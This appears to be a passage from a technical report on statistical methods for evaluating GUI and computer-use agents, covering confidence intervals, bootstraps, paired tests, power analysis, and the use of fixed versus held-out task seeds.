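The simplest and safest stopping rule is a fixed number of runs, chosen before the test, because adding runs until the agent reaches a target inflates the measured success rate.

An evaluator who only needs a yes-or-no decision can save runs with a sequential test, which Mahmud and colleagues mention as a way to stop once the results have confirmed or ruled out a threshold. The classic version compares two possible success rates after every run. Suppose an agent is good enough at 90% and not good enough at 70%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of error either way. The total starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, and each failure adds ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. The evaluator stops and accepts the agent if the total rises above 2.94, or stops and rejects it if the total falls below −2.94.

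Twelve successes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and three failures in a row are enough to reject it. The test takes roughly 20 to 25 runs on average if the true rate is one of the two rates being tested, while a test with a fixed number of runs would need about 40. It can take longer if the true rate is between the two, so the evaluator should also set a maximum number of runs. Each run needs a new random instance, because repeating the same one would only measure how often the agent succeeds on that instance.

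The success rate at stopping is biased, for the same reason as in the 85% example. An evaluator who also wants to estimate the rate should use a separate, fixed set of runs.

### Testing on fewer tasks

Running only some of the tasks also cuts costs. To choose the 50 OSWorld tasks in CUA-SPEEDRUN from 295, Aggarwal and colleagues described each task by 18 numbers, two for each of nine agents: the agent's partial score and whether it fully completed the task. Two tasks are close together if the agents did similarly on them.

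The program then searches for a subset with the same spread of patterns as the full set. It favours tasks that are close to many others in the benchmark and avoids choosing near-duplicates. It starts from 100 different subsets, swaps one task at a time in each for as long as a swap improves the match, and keeps the best result.

To choose the number of tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the search with each agent left out in turn. They picked the smallest subset whose ranking of the left-out agents had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the full set's ranking. They also required subsets with one task fewer and one task more to meet this threshold.

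On OSWorld, the 50 tasks took 15% of the time of the full set. The savings vary a lot between benchmarks, as the same rule kept 26 of 143 tasks in CUA-World but 52 of 63 in OSWorld 2.0. With 32 OSWorld tasks, the method's estimates of an agent's full score were off by 4.4 points on average, compared with 5.1 for random tasks balanced by difficulty and 5.9 for purely random ones. This advantage is modest, and the method needs full results from several agents first.

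The best agents are also hard to separate with a subset like this. One OSWorld task is worth 2 points, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored exactly 91.6% in at least one setting. A high rank correlation among nine agents of widely different ability doesn't show that the subset can correctly rank three nearly equal ones. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the subsets may need new validation as agents improve.

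The rule for choosing tasks can matter as much as their number. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions? (2026)* examined comparisons between agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks from several code repositories. With 75% of the tasks, the share of undecided comparisons fell below the 25% target when the subset had to include at least one task from every repository, but stayed above it when each repository's minimum was proportional to its size. Readers of a report therefore need to know how the tasks were chosen as well as how many there were.

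For parameterised benchmarks, choosing a subset from seed-30 results has the further problem of grouping templates by how agents did on one instance of each. A template may seem easy only because the category in that instance happened to be visible. The selection would need results from several seeds, and those extra runs would cancel much of the saving from using a subset.

Dropping templates to run more seeds on the rest is also usually a mistake. If the success rates of the 116 templates average 45%, with a standard deviation of 35 points between templates, one run of each template gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the suite average. Using the same 116 runs for four seeds on each of 29 randomly chosen templates raises the standard error to 6.5 points, because most of the templates are left out. An evaluator who wants the suite's average should keep all the templates and run each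 on as many seeds as the budget allows. Running more seeds on fewer templates makes sense only when the question is about those tasks.

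## Computing uncertainty and comparing two agents

For n runs with a measured success rate p̂, most textbooks give the 95% confidence interval as

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This is the Wald interval, which works well for a few hundred runs with a middling success rate. When the measured rate is 0% or 100%, however, the term under the square root is zero, so the interval has no width. Three successes in three runs give an interval from 100% to 100%, although an agent with a true success rate of 70% would succeed three times in a row about a third of the time.

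### The Wilson interval

The Wald interval fails at the extremes because it calculates the noise from the measured rate. The Wilson interval, which this report has used for most of its ranges so far, calculates the noise from each possible true rate instead. It contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two limits, with z = 1.96:

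(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

If all n runs succeed, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). For three runs that is 3/6.84, so the interval goes from 44% to 100%.

| Successes | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 2 of 3 | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 3 of 20 | −1% to 31% | 5% to 36% |
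| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% |

Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value in simulated tests. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that Wald intervals reached only 92.5% even with 100 test questions, while Wilson intervals did well at every sample size they tried. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that assumes at the start that every success rate is equally likely. For three successes in three runs, this interval is 40% to 99%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the Wilson interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly wider but always has at least 95% coverage.

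D'Oro and colleagues found a much larger shortfall in a simulation with three runs per configuration, where the Wald interval had 25% coverage and the Wilson interval about 95%. They based the simulation on results from DigiWorld, where nearly every configuration had a measured success rate of 0% or 100%, and assigned each configuration a plausible true rate. Configurations with three failures got a true rate of 12.5% on average. With rates like these, about three quarters of the simulated tests end in all successes or all failures, and in those cases the Wald interval always misses the true rate.

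The 25% holds only if no configuration is impossible or certain for the agent. If an agent's true success rate on a configuration is exactly zero, the interval from 0% to 0% is correct. But an evaluator can't know that from three runs, so the Wilson interval is still the better choice.

The Wilson interval assumes that runs are independent. It therefore works for repeated runs on one task instance or single runs on fresh instances, as with M3A's 20 failures, but not for several runs on each of several instances.

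### The hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap treats the collected results as a stand-in for everything the evaluator might have collected. A program draws many artificial data sets from those results, and the spread of their scores indicates the uncertainty. In a hierarchical bootstrap, the program draws at each level of the data in turn. The version that D'Oro and colleagues propose works like this:

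1. Within each app, draw templates at random until there are as many as the app has. The program puts each template back after drawing it, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn template, draw from its tested configurations in the same way, with separate draws for the task parameters, user data, theme and starting screen.
3. For each drawn configuration, draw as many runs as the agent made on it, again with replacement.
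4. Average the results within each app, then average the apps.
5. Repeat all this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Suppose an app has ten templates, and an agent succeeds in all 20 runs on five of them and fails all 20 runs on each of the others. Its score is 50%. Treating the 200 runs as independent coin flips gives an interval from 43% to 57%. Resampling only the runs within each template gives an interval of zero width, because every run on a template has the same result. Resampling the templates gives an interval from about 20% to 80%, which fairly reflects how precisely ten templates can measure the agent's success on the app.

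The coin-flip interval is too narrow because it counts 200 pieces of evidence when there are really only ten.

### How well the bootstrap worked in simulations

To test the method, D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark with 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs per configuration. They knew the true score in each of 200 simulated tests, so they could count how often the interval contained it.

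| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and templates | 95% |

With 200 simulations, the measured 95% is compatible with a true coverage of 91% to 97%.

Coverage was low without templates because of the simulation's inputs. Success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points across templates of the same app but only about 5 points across configurations of the same template, so most of the uncertainty in the suite's score came from the templates.

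The rise from 17% to 56% is weak evidence that the configurations themselves matter, because the interval's extra width probably comes from counting run-to-run noise twice. Redrawing the configurations already includes the noise in their measured rates, and redrawing the runs adds it again. If the simulation shifted each configuration independently, the 5-point shifts would almost average out over 27 configurations, so correctly accounting for them would barely widen the interval.

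This double counting can make the interval too wide. D'Oro and colleagues also simulated apps in which all templates and configurations were equally difficult. The full bootstrap's intervals averaged 6.1 points wide and always contained the true score. Redrawing only the runs gave intervals 1.3 points wide that contained it 86% of the time, so a width of less than 2 points would have been enough for 95%. An interval that is too wide seldom leads to a false claim, but it can hide a real difference between two agents.

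### What the bootstrap assumes

The simulations took their success rates and spreads from DigiWorld's results, so they show that the method works on data resembling DigiWorld. AndroidWorld has only about six templates per app. If an app has one template, every redraw returns it, so the app adds no template uncertainty. With two templates, the bootstrap captures on average only half of the variance between them.

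Other researchers have found similar problems with simpler bootstraps. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found them overconfident in nearly every simulation with fewer than 100 test items and advises against them at that size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a bootstrap that failed with only a handful of runs to resample. Like the Wald interval, a bootstrap interval also has zero width if the agent fails every run. For a single success rate, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests fixing this by adding one success and one failure to the data before resampling.

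The evaluator can check the bootstrap interval by computing the standard error of the suite's score directly. For each app, the evaluator divides the variance of the templates' average success rates by the number of templates. They then add these values over all A apps, take the square root and divide by A to get the standard error. The bootstrap interval should be about four standard errors wide, and a much narrower or wider interval needs explaining.

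The bootstrap doesn't resample the apps, because D'Oro and colleagues treat them as a deliberate selection, not a random sample. The interval therefore describes the agent's performance on similar tasks in the same 15 apps and is too narrow for predictions about other apps. The app success rates in the simulation ranged from 16% to 62%. If they were spread evenly over that range, choosing 15 apps at random would give a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

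An evaluator who cares only about the existing templates shouldn't redraw them, which makes the interval narrower. The evaluator has to decide which of these questions the test should answer, because that can't be determined from the data.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on DigiWorld

D'Oro and colleagues used the hierarchical bootstrap to compare three models on DigiWorld. GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower than Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those two had similar scores with broadly overlapping intervals, and the paper concludes that the difference between them is not statistically meaningful.

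That may well be right, but overlapping intervals don't establish it. Suppose two agents' independent scores are 60% and 48%, each with a standard error of 4 points. Their 95% intervals, 52% to 68% and 40% to 56%, overlap. But the 12-point difference has a standard error of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, so it is statistically significant (p = 0.03). For two equally precise scores, the intervals stop overlapping at a difference of 3.9 times the standard error of each score, while 2.8 times is enough for significance. Arawjo writes that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question" of which agent is best. An interval for the difference does answer it, and the same bootstrap can produce one by computing the difference between the agents in every redraw.

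D'Oro and colleagues also estimated how much someone choosing between Claude and Gemini for each app would lose by relying on overconfident intervals. They split the data in half 500 times to find the probability of picking the worse model, then multiplied that probability by the gap between the models to get what they call expected regret. It fell from 9.8% with Wald intervals to 6.0% with the hierarchical bootstrap, because three apps had a winner under the Wald intervals but not under the bootstrap.

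This measure favors cautious methods too much. A method that never declared a winner would have no regret, even though someone deploying one of the two models must still choose between them. The percentages also appear to be sums over the 15 apps, in which case the saving is only about a quarter of a percentage point per app.

### Giving both agents the same instances

A comparison is more precise when both agents attempt the same task instances, because the difficulty they share cancels out. In the expense form example, half of the categories are visible and half are hidden. If both agents always fail on hidden categories, while agent A succeeds on 90% of the visible ones and agent B on 70%, their true success rates are 45% and 35%.

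If each agent gets its own 100 random expenses, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of 6.9 points. Part of that error arises because one agent may draw more hidden categories than the other. If both get the same 100 expenses, the standard error falls to 4.0 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 300 expenses per agent to get the same standard error.

On AndroidWorld, pairing requires the same master seed, number of combinations and version of the generating code for both agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that choosing the pairs after looking at the results biases the comparison. For example, an evaluator might remove an instance because the emulator froze for agent A, but would have kept it if A had succeeded. The rule for discarding runs should therefore be set before the test and apply to both agents.

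Pairing helps only if the agents tend to find the same instances difficult. An agent that works from text and one that works from screenshots might fail on quite different instances, and then the gain would be small. Bowyer and colleagues point out that pairing can even increase the variance if one agent tends to succeed where the other fails.

### McNemar's test

Suppose A and B each attempt the same 100 instances once, with these results:

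| | B succeeds | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A succeeds | 50 | 14 |
| A fails | 6 | 30 |

A scores 64% and B scores 56%. On 80 instances they had the same outcome, which reveals nothing about which agent is better. On the other 20, A won 14 and B won 6. If the agents were equally good, each of these 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

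χ² = (14 − 6)² / (14 + 6) = 3.2

This gives p ≈ 0.07, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 64% with 56% as if they came from separate instances would give p = 0.25.

The χ² formula is an approximation, and with few disagreements it can lead to a different conclusion from the exact test. If B had won five instances instead of six, the formula would give p = 0.04 and the exact test 0.06. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, uses the exact test because the two methods put its own results on opposite sides of 0.05. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of the exact test as a compromise. It counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 14 against 6, the exact test gives 0.12 and the mid-p version 0.08.

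An interval for the difference is more informative than any of these p-values. The Bonett-Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired successes and failures, adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the total before applying the usual formula. Here it runs from −1 to 17 points. The test hasn't shown that A is better or that the agents are equal, and A could be far ahead.

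### Comparing agents with several runs per instance

McNemar's test requires one result per agent on each instance. Five runs on the same instance don't make five independent pairs, so the evaluator has to combine them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined three runs per task in their OSWorld comparisons. They applied McNemar's test to whether an agent solved the task in all three runs, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to its number of successes. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences in these counts by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases.

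The tests sometimes gave different results. When the researchers rewrote the instructions, Kimi K2.5 had a net gain of nine fully reliable tasks, which wasn't significant, but its number of successes per task rose significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a significant net gain of 22 fully reliable tasks but no significant change in successes per task. Their version of McNemar's test doesn't count an improvement from one success to two, so evaluators should choose a test before seeing the results, based on whether average success or complete reliability matters.

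Instances of the same template are not independent either. The simplest solution is to calculate the average difference between A and B on each template, then treat each template as one observation.

A paired hierarchical bootstrap preserves more of the data's structure. *GraSP* (2026), a study of how agents combine skills, uses one for three runs over the same set of tasks. Each resample draws runs, then tasks within those runs, and scores both methods on the same selection. For a GUI test, it makes sense to use the same sampled templates and instances for both agents but to sample each agent's runs separately, because agent A's second run on an instance is unrelated to agent B's second run.

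*GraSP* also corrects for its six comparisons using Holm's method. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first one that fails. Such a correction matters for benchmark tables because ranking eight agents involves 28 pairs, and without it some of them are likely to look different by chance.

Sometimes a comparison of two agents should end without a decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* has the evaluator set the smallest worthwhile improvement in advance and leave the comparison unresolved if the results don't settle it. With a threshold of zero, where any lead counts, meeting the paper's targets took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark for coding agents that use apps, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures come from replaying finished tests in random order, so they reflect how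 closely matched the agents on those leaderboards were and don't carry over to a new pair.

### How many runs a small gain takes

Before starting a comparison, an evaluator can estimate its power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the score of one pass through a suite has a standard deviation of σ, and the true difference is Δ, each agent needs

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

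passes for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured σ for coding agents. They ran agents built from three models and two frameworks ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine passes per agent (4,500 task attempts), and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 (18,000 attempts).

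These numbers hold the 500 tasks fixed, so they cover only run-to-run noise.

GUI suites are usually smaller, so their scores are noisier. If an agent's score on AndroidWorld's 116 templates varies by 2.6 points between passes, as in the earlier estimate for M3A, detecting a 5-point gain takes five passes per agent and detecting a 2-point gain takes 27.

For paired instances with one run each, the required number depends on d, the share of instances on which the agents disagree:

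number of instances = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

In the McNemar example, d was 20% and the difference was 8 points. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power takes about 240 instances, so a test with 100 would miss it more often than not. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same amount of disagreement takes about 3,900. Those instances would have to come from many templates, or the result would apply only to a few kinds of task.

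Comparisons on a single task can be much less reliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared pairings using only three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Their scores were continuous instead of pass or fail, but anyone choosing a GUI agent after a few tries on one task faces the same problem.

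### Claims about training methods

Showing that one training method is better than another requires training several agents with each method and testing each agent repeatedly. Even a perfect measurement of one agent doesn't show how well another agent trained the same way would perform.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the results looked like those of two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer noted that all the papers Henderson's group had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and proposed using power analysis to choose the number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues argued for reporting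 intervals instead of single scores. D'Oro and colleagues use an extension of that paper's bootstrap for GUI agents.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied the problem while trying to train a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent out of specific mistakes on copies of websites. On the copy of the job site Indeed, for example, the agent never clicked the "Remote" filter because it treated the filter as already on. They trained the agent with each combination of three sets of training data and eight training seeds, then measured how often it chose the right action on screenshots where it had previously gone wrong.

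The shares of variance below follow from the standard deviations in their paper:

| Source of variation | Stopping after an order (Fiverr) | Choosing the right field (Shopify) | Clicking the filter (Indeed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Remaining run-to-run variation | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Choice of test screenshots | 23% | 35% | 7% |

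The training seed mattered least in two of the three cases and never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation. A researcher who varied only the seed, not the training data, would therefore have underestimated how much the result could change, especially on Indeed. The remaining variation includes differences between training runs that no seed controls. Two training runs with an identical set-up gave success rates of 5% and then 86%.

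Retesting the same trained agent added almost no variation. The agent only had to choose one action on a fixed screenshot in this test, so the result is consistent with the run-to-run noise in full GUI tests.

On Indeed, about 60% of the training runs had success rates near 80% and the rest were near 9%, so an average of about 50% would describe almost none of them. The evidence for two separate peaks is only suggestive, since the test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07 with ten training runs and p = 0.38 with five.

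An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 successes out of 14 on this problem and concluded that training couldn't fix it. Sahu and Pandey withdrew this claim after five new training runs scored 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. They also withdrew a smooth curve relating success to the amount of training data, which disappeared when they repeated the experiment with other data.

With only three draws of training data, the true standard deviation between draws could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it, so the 48% is very rough. The breakdown also covers only one agent and three kinds of mistake.

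Sahu and Pandey calculate that a 7.7-point gain that another group reported on AndroidWorld would have the wrong sign 33% to 44% of the time if each method were trained only once. They assume a standard deviation of about 30 points between training runs, as on Indeed. This estimate may be too high, because an average over AndroidWorld's 116 templates probably varies much less than the success rate on one difficult action.

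Sahu and Pandey also tested whether the training helped with whole tasks. On a copy of LinkedIn, a trained agent completed 8 of 20 attempts and the original agent completed 0 of 15 (p = 0.006). However, they added attempts after the early results looked promising, partly to reach significance, which makes the p-value too low. In an earlier version of these tests, two identical configurations scored 5 out of 5 and 0 out of 5 because the server reloaded the model before every attempt, so they changed the setup to keep the model loaded.

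The power formula works for comparing training methods if σ is the standard deviation between training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a σ of about 5 points in its own experiments. With that σ, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 training runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Two of the difficult corrections in Sahu and Pandey's study differed by 18 points, and detecting that difference took about 46 training runs per method.

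Extra tests of the same trained agent can't replace these training runs. Suppose a method's score has a standard deviation of 5 points across training runs, and a single pass through the test suite adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Training once and testing ten times gives a standard error of 5.1 points for the method's average score, compared with 1.8 points for training ten times and testing each agent once.

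## When to fix the seed, when to change it, and what to report

A fixed seed gives a poor estimate of an agent's overall success rate on a task, but it is the right choice for several other purposes.

Debugging is the clearest reason to fix the seed. If an agent fails to enter a "Food" expense, its developer needs to test the same expense again to find out whether a change fixed the problem. With a new seed, the agent might succeed only because the new expense's category was already visible. Regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one did, also need old instances. A developer can save every instance that exposed a bug and run them all before each release. The average success rate on these instances means little, because they were selected for the agent's past failures. A single failure is also weak evidence of a bug. An agent with a 98% chance of success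 on each of 100 instances will fail at least one of them in 87% of passes, so it makes sense to rerun a failed instance a few times before looking for a bug.

Fixed seeds also help with comparisons. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses one instance of each AndroidWorld template, at seed 30, so that every method gets identical goals. *Coati* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, also gives all its agents the seed-30 instances and runs each one three times. Another reason to keep a seed is consistency with earlier results. Rawles and colleagues left their single-seed scores in the main table for this reason, even though they recommend the mean across seeds as the best summary.

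Finally, a single seed produces only 116 instances, few enough for a person to check by hand. Such a check can catch faults in the tasks themselves. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults in AndroidWorld that appear only with certain draws. One task asks the agent to delete all recipes that use a given ingredient. Eight of the 120 possible ingredients are capitalized, and for these the check finds no match and passes the agent only if it deletes nothing. Two calendar tasks can ask for the next upcoming event but count one that has already passed as the correct answer. Twenty seeds produce 2,320 instances, too many to check by hand, so an evaluator would have to check only the ones the agent failed and a sample of the rest.

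Only two of these reasons, cost and ease of checking, favour a single seed. A published list of 20 seeds is just as reproducible, and two agents can be tested on the same list as easily as on the same seed. The list can include seed 30, with its score reported separately for comparison with older papers.

### How a score on one seed creeps up

Developing an agent on one seed systematically overstates its ability, whereas a lucky seed does so only by chance. Suppose a developer runs ten equally good versions on seed 30 and keeps the one with the highest score. If run-to-run noise is 2.6 points, as in the earlier estimate for M3A, that version will score about 4 points above its true rate on those instances. Rerunning it removes this error.

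A second error, which rerunning can't remove, occurs when the developer reads the logs of the failed runs and changes the agent until it succeeds on the same seed. If seed 30 happens to put the right expense category three swipes away, telling the agent to swipe three times will fix the failure. The agent will then pass that instance every time but may overshoot when the category is only one swipe away.

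### A script that never looks at the screen

D'Oro and colleagues recorded successful runs by a frontier model and built a "replay agent", a script of about 1 MB that repeats the recorded clicks, taps and keystrokes in order without seeing the screen.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success rate | Replay script's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
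| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

MobileWorld is a newer set of 201 phone tasks. D'Oro and colleagues used the 96 that their infrastructure could run reliably. Like OSWorld's tasks, MobileWorld's always start from the same state. On DigiWorld, the user data, theme, starting screen and task parameters changed between evaluations, and the script succeeded only at simple navigation, such as logging out or opening the contacts list, where the button is always in the same place.

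The script's score on a static benchmark follows from a short argument. Let pᵢ be the source model's chance of success on task i, and suppose the researchers record k independent runs of each task. The script has something to replay if at least one of the k runs succeeded. All k runs fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k, so it has a recording with probability

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k.

In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same final state, so the script succeeds on exactly the tasks that have a recorded success. The expression above is then the script's chance of success on task i, and averaging it over all tasks gives the source model's pass@k.

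The script's expected score is never lower than the model's own success rate, because (1 − pᵢ)^k can't exceed 1 − pᵢ. If the model completes a task half the time, the script completes it with probability 0.875 after three recordings. With enough recordings, the script's score approaches the share of tasks that the model can complete at all.

Real desktops aren't quite deterministic, since runs from the same OSWorld snapshot differed. If replaying a recorded success works with probability r, the script's expected score is r × pass@k. The script's lead on OSWorld was only half a point, or about two tasks if the test covered all 369. The lead may have been small because some replays failed or because there were few recordings per task. With only one recording per task, the script and the model would have the same expected score even in a deterministic environment.

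### What the script implies about ordinary agents

The experiment shows that a high score on a static benchmark doesn't prove that an agent can read a screen. Someone could build an agent that gets the same score without seeing the screen, and a model whose training data included successful runs of the test tasks might rely partly on memory.

The script's success doesn't show that ordinary agents repeat fixed actions. Claude found all the script's action sequences, presumably by reading the screen. Claude also succeeded on 45.7% of DigiWorld's varied tasks, compared with 6.9% for the script, so most of Claude's success there can't come from repeating fixed actions. Claude's drop from 70.6% on OSWorld to 45.7% on DigiWorld doesn't measure memorization, because the two benchmarks have different tasks. A better test is to run one agent on familiar and fresh seeds of the same templates. If it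 does clearly worse on the fresh seeds, its developers probably tuned it to the familiar instances, or its model memorized them.

D'Oro and colleagues also object to pass@k for GUI agents in general. Someone who asks a model for code can generate ten candidates, test them and keep the one that works, but if an agent sends money to the wrong person, a correct second attempt doesn't undo the transfer. I think this objection is right when the goal is to predict how useful an agent will be. Pass@k is still informative for a developer who wants to know whether the agent ever finds a solution, for example before training it by reinforcement learning.

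The argument also applies to AndroidWorld if the seed never changes. With a new seed, the script would text the old message to the old number and fail. Favreau and colleagues found that 92 of the 116 tasks had fresh instances on their new seeds. The other 24 presumably have nothing to redraw, so a blind script could still score up to 21%.

### Development seeds and held-out seeds

Researchers who train agents on video games met this problem earlier, because agents could memorize a fixed set of levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues therefore used a program to generate levels and tested agents on levels they had not trained on.

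For GUI agents, task seeds can do the same job:

1. Develop the agent on one set of seeds, with as many reruns and log readings as necessary.
2. Freeze the code, the prompts and the model version.
3. Draw new seeds, preferably from a public random source or with the help of someone outside the team, and run them once. The result counts whatever it is.
4. Publish the seeds, the parameters they produced and the outcome of every run.
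5. Add these seeds to the development set and draw new ones for the next release.

The last step is necessary because developers will start tuning to a published list, even if they don't mean to. To compare two releases, the evaluator should run both on the new seeds, because a difference between the new score and the old published one could come from the agent, the instances, or both.

Favreau and colleagues followed most of this procedure for Minitap, a phone agent that splits each task between several language models. They developed it through 27 iterations on 12 seeds (30, 31 and 40 to 49), froze the code, and then tested it on seeds 71, 72 and 73, which they had declared in advance. Minitap's average success rate was 98.0% (95% interval 96.0% to 99.7%), and it completed 94.0% of the tasks on all three seeds.

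An early version of the agent completed 91 tasks (78.4%) on seed 30 and 102 (87.9%) on seed 31, so a developer who tested only one seed could misjudge it. Seventeen tasks had different outcomes, and 14 of them favoured seed 31. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

Easier parameters probably don't explain the gap in favor of seed 31. AndroidWorld draws the parameters of each template separately, so a new seed should make some tasks easier and others harder. A 14-to-3 split is therefore as unlikely with parameter effects as with noise alone. One of the 14 tasks, turning the screen brightness to maximum, has no parameters. Minitap's simpler baseline, a single agent, completed 51 tasks on both seeds. The gap was either a fluke or the result of something that affected a whole set of runs, such as the load on the machines. A rerun of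 seed 30 might have shown which.

### What held-out seeds can't catch

New seeds change the instances but keep the templates, so they can't reveal whether an agent is fitted to a template's quirks. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent copies reimbursable expenses from a text file. The file marks them with the word "Reimbursable" in their notes, but the check passes only if the copied notes omit that word. The early versions of Minitap failed this task in all 24 runs. The final version has a rule that such markers are not part of the record, and it succeeded on at least one held-out seed.

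In another task, the agent must find the first event after a given time, and the expected answer is an event that starts exactly at that time. The final version has a general rule to include items exactly on a limit. Both rules are sensible enough, and Favreau and colleagues describe them openly. But the tasks have the same quirks on every seed, so success on seeds 71 to 73 doesn't show that the rules would help elsewhere.

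Testing on other templates or another benchmark can show whether an improvement carries over. Favreau and colleagues tried both versions on the Android port of MiniWoB++, which they had never used for development. The success rate rose by 7.1 points, compared with about 15 points on AndroidWorld. Part of the improvement seems to carry over, although one of their two statistical methods didn't rule out a gain of zero. The gain may also be smaller because some of the changes help less with short tasks on simple web pages.

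Training on the benchmark's own templates raises the same problem. According to a leaderboard note that Favreau and colleagues cite, the developers of AGI-0, one of the top-ranked agents, trained its models on AndroidWorld tasks. Fresh seeds would test whether those models can handle new instances of the same tasks, but not whether they can handle an unfamiliar app.

### AndroidWorld scores in late 2026

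Scores on AndroidWorld are close to the ceiling. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the harder *MobileWorld* benchmark partly because agents had passed 90% on AndroidWorld. On 9 November 2026, AndroidWorld's public leaderboard listed five agents at 100% and Google's Artemis at 99.1%. The leaderboard has columns for pass@1, the number of trials and pass@k, but none for seeds. Developers submit their own scores, and Favreau and colleagues found that every top entry with a stated number of trials had only one trial.

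A perfect score in one pass is weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% Wilson interval for 116 successes in 116 tasks has a lower bound of 97%. Minitap's agent, with a 98% success rate, would complete all 116 tasks in roughly 6% to 10% of passes, so a developer who ran it for ten passes and submitted the best would have about an even chance of a perfect score. Distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 99% one with 80% power would take about 20 passes of each agent.

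In their leaderboard table, Favreau and colleagues list Minitap's pass@3 of 100% next to other agents' scores from a single trial. They state clearly which measure they use, but the figure to compare with the others is 98.0%, the mean of Minitap's scores on the three held-out seeds (98.3%, 96.6% and 99.1%).

There is another difficulty with this pass@3. Each of the three runs used a new seed, so the measure combines parameter effects with run-to-run noise. *Coati* reports pass^3 over repeated runs of the same seed-30 instances, which includes only the noise. Take an agent that enters expenses correctly 90% of the time when the category is visible and never when it is hidden, with half the draws of each kind:

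| Three runs | pass@3 | pass^3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the same random instance | 50% | 36% |
| On three different random instances | 83% | 9% |

Using a new instance for each run raises pass@3 and lowers pass^3 whenever the task parameters affect success, so a paper that uses either measure has to say whether the instance changed between runs. Midscene reports a pass@1 of 93.10% (108 tasks), a pass@2 of 95.69% (111) and a pass@3 of 97.41% (113). These figures count the tasks that the agent completed at least once, and they don't show how many it would complete every time.

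Test conditions can matter more than the seed. In *Coati*'s test, a version of Artemis that used only Android's accessibility interface averaged 77.6%, with a pass^3 of 69.8%, far below its leaderboard score. *Coati* attributes such gaps to two deliberate choices in its test, not to the language model.

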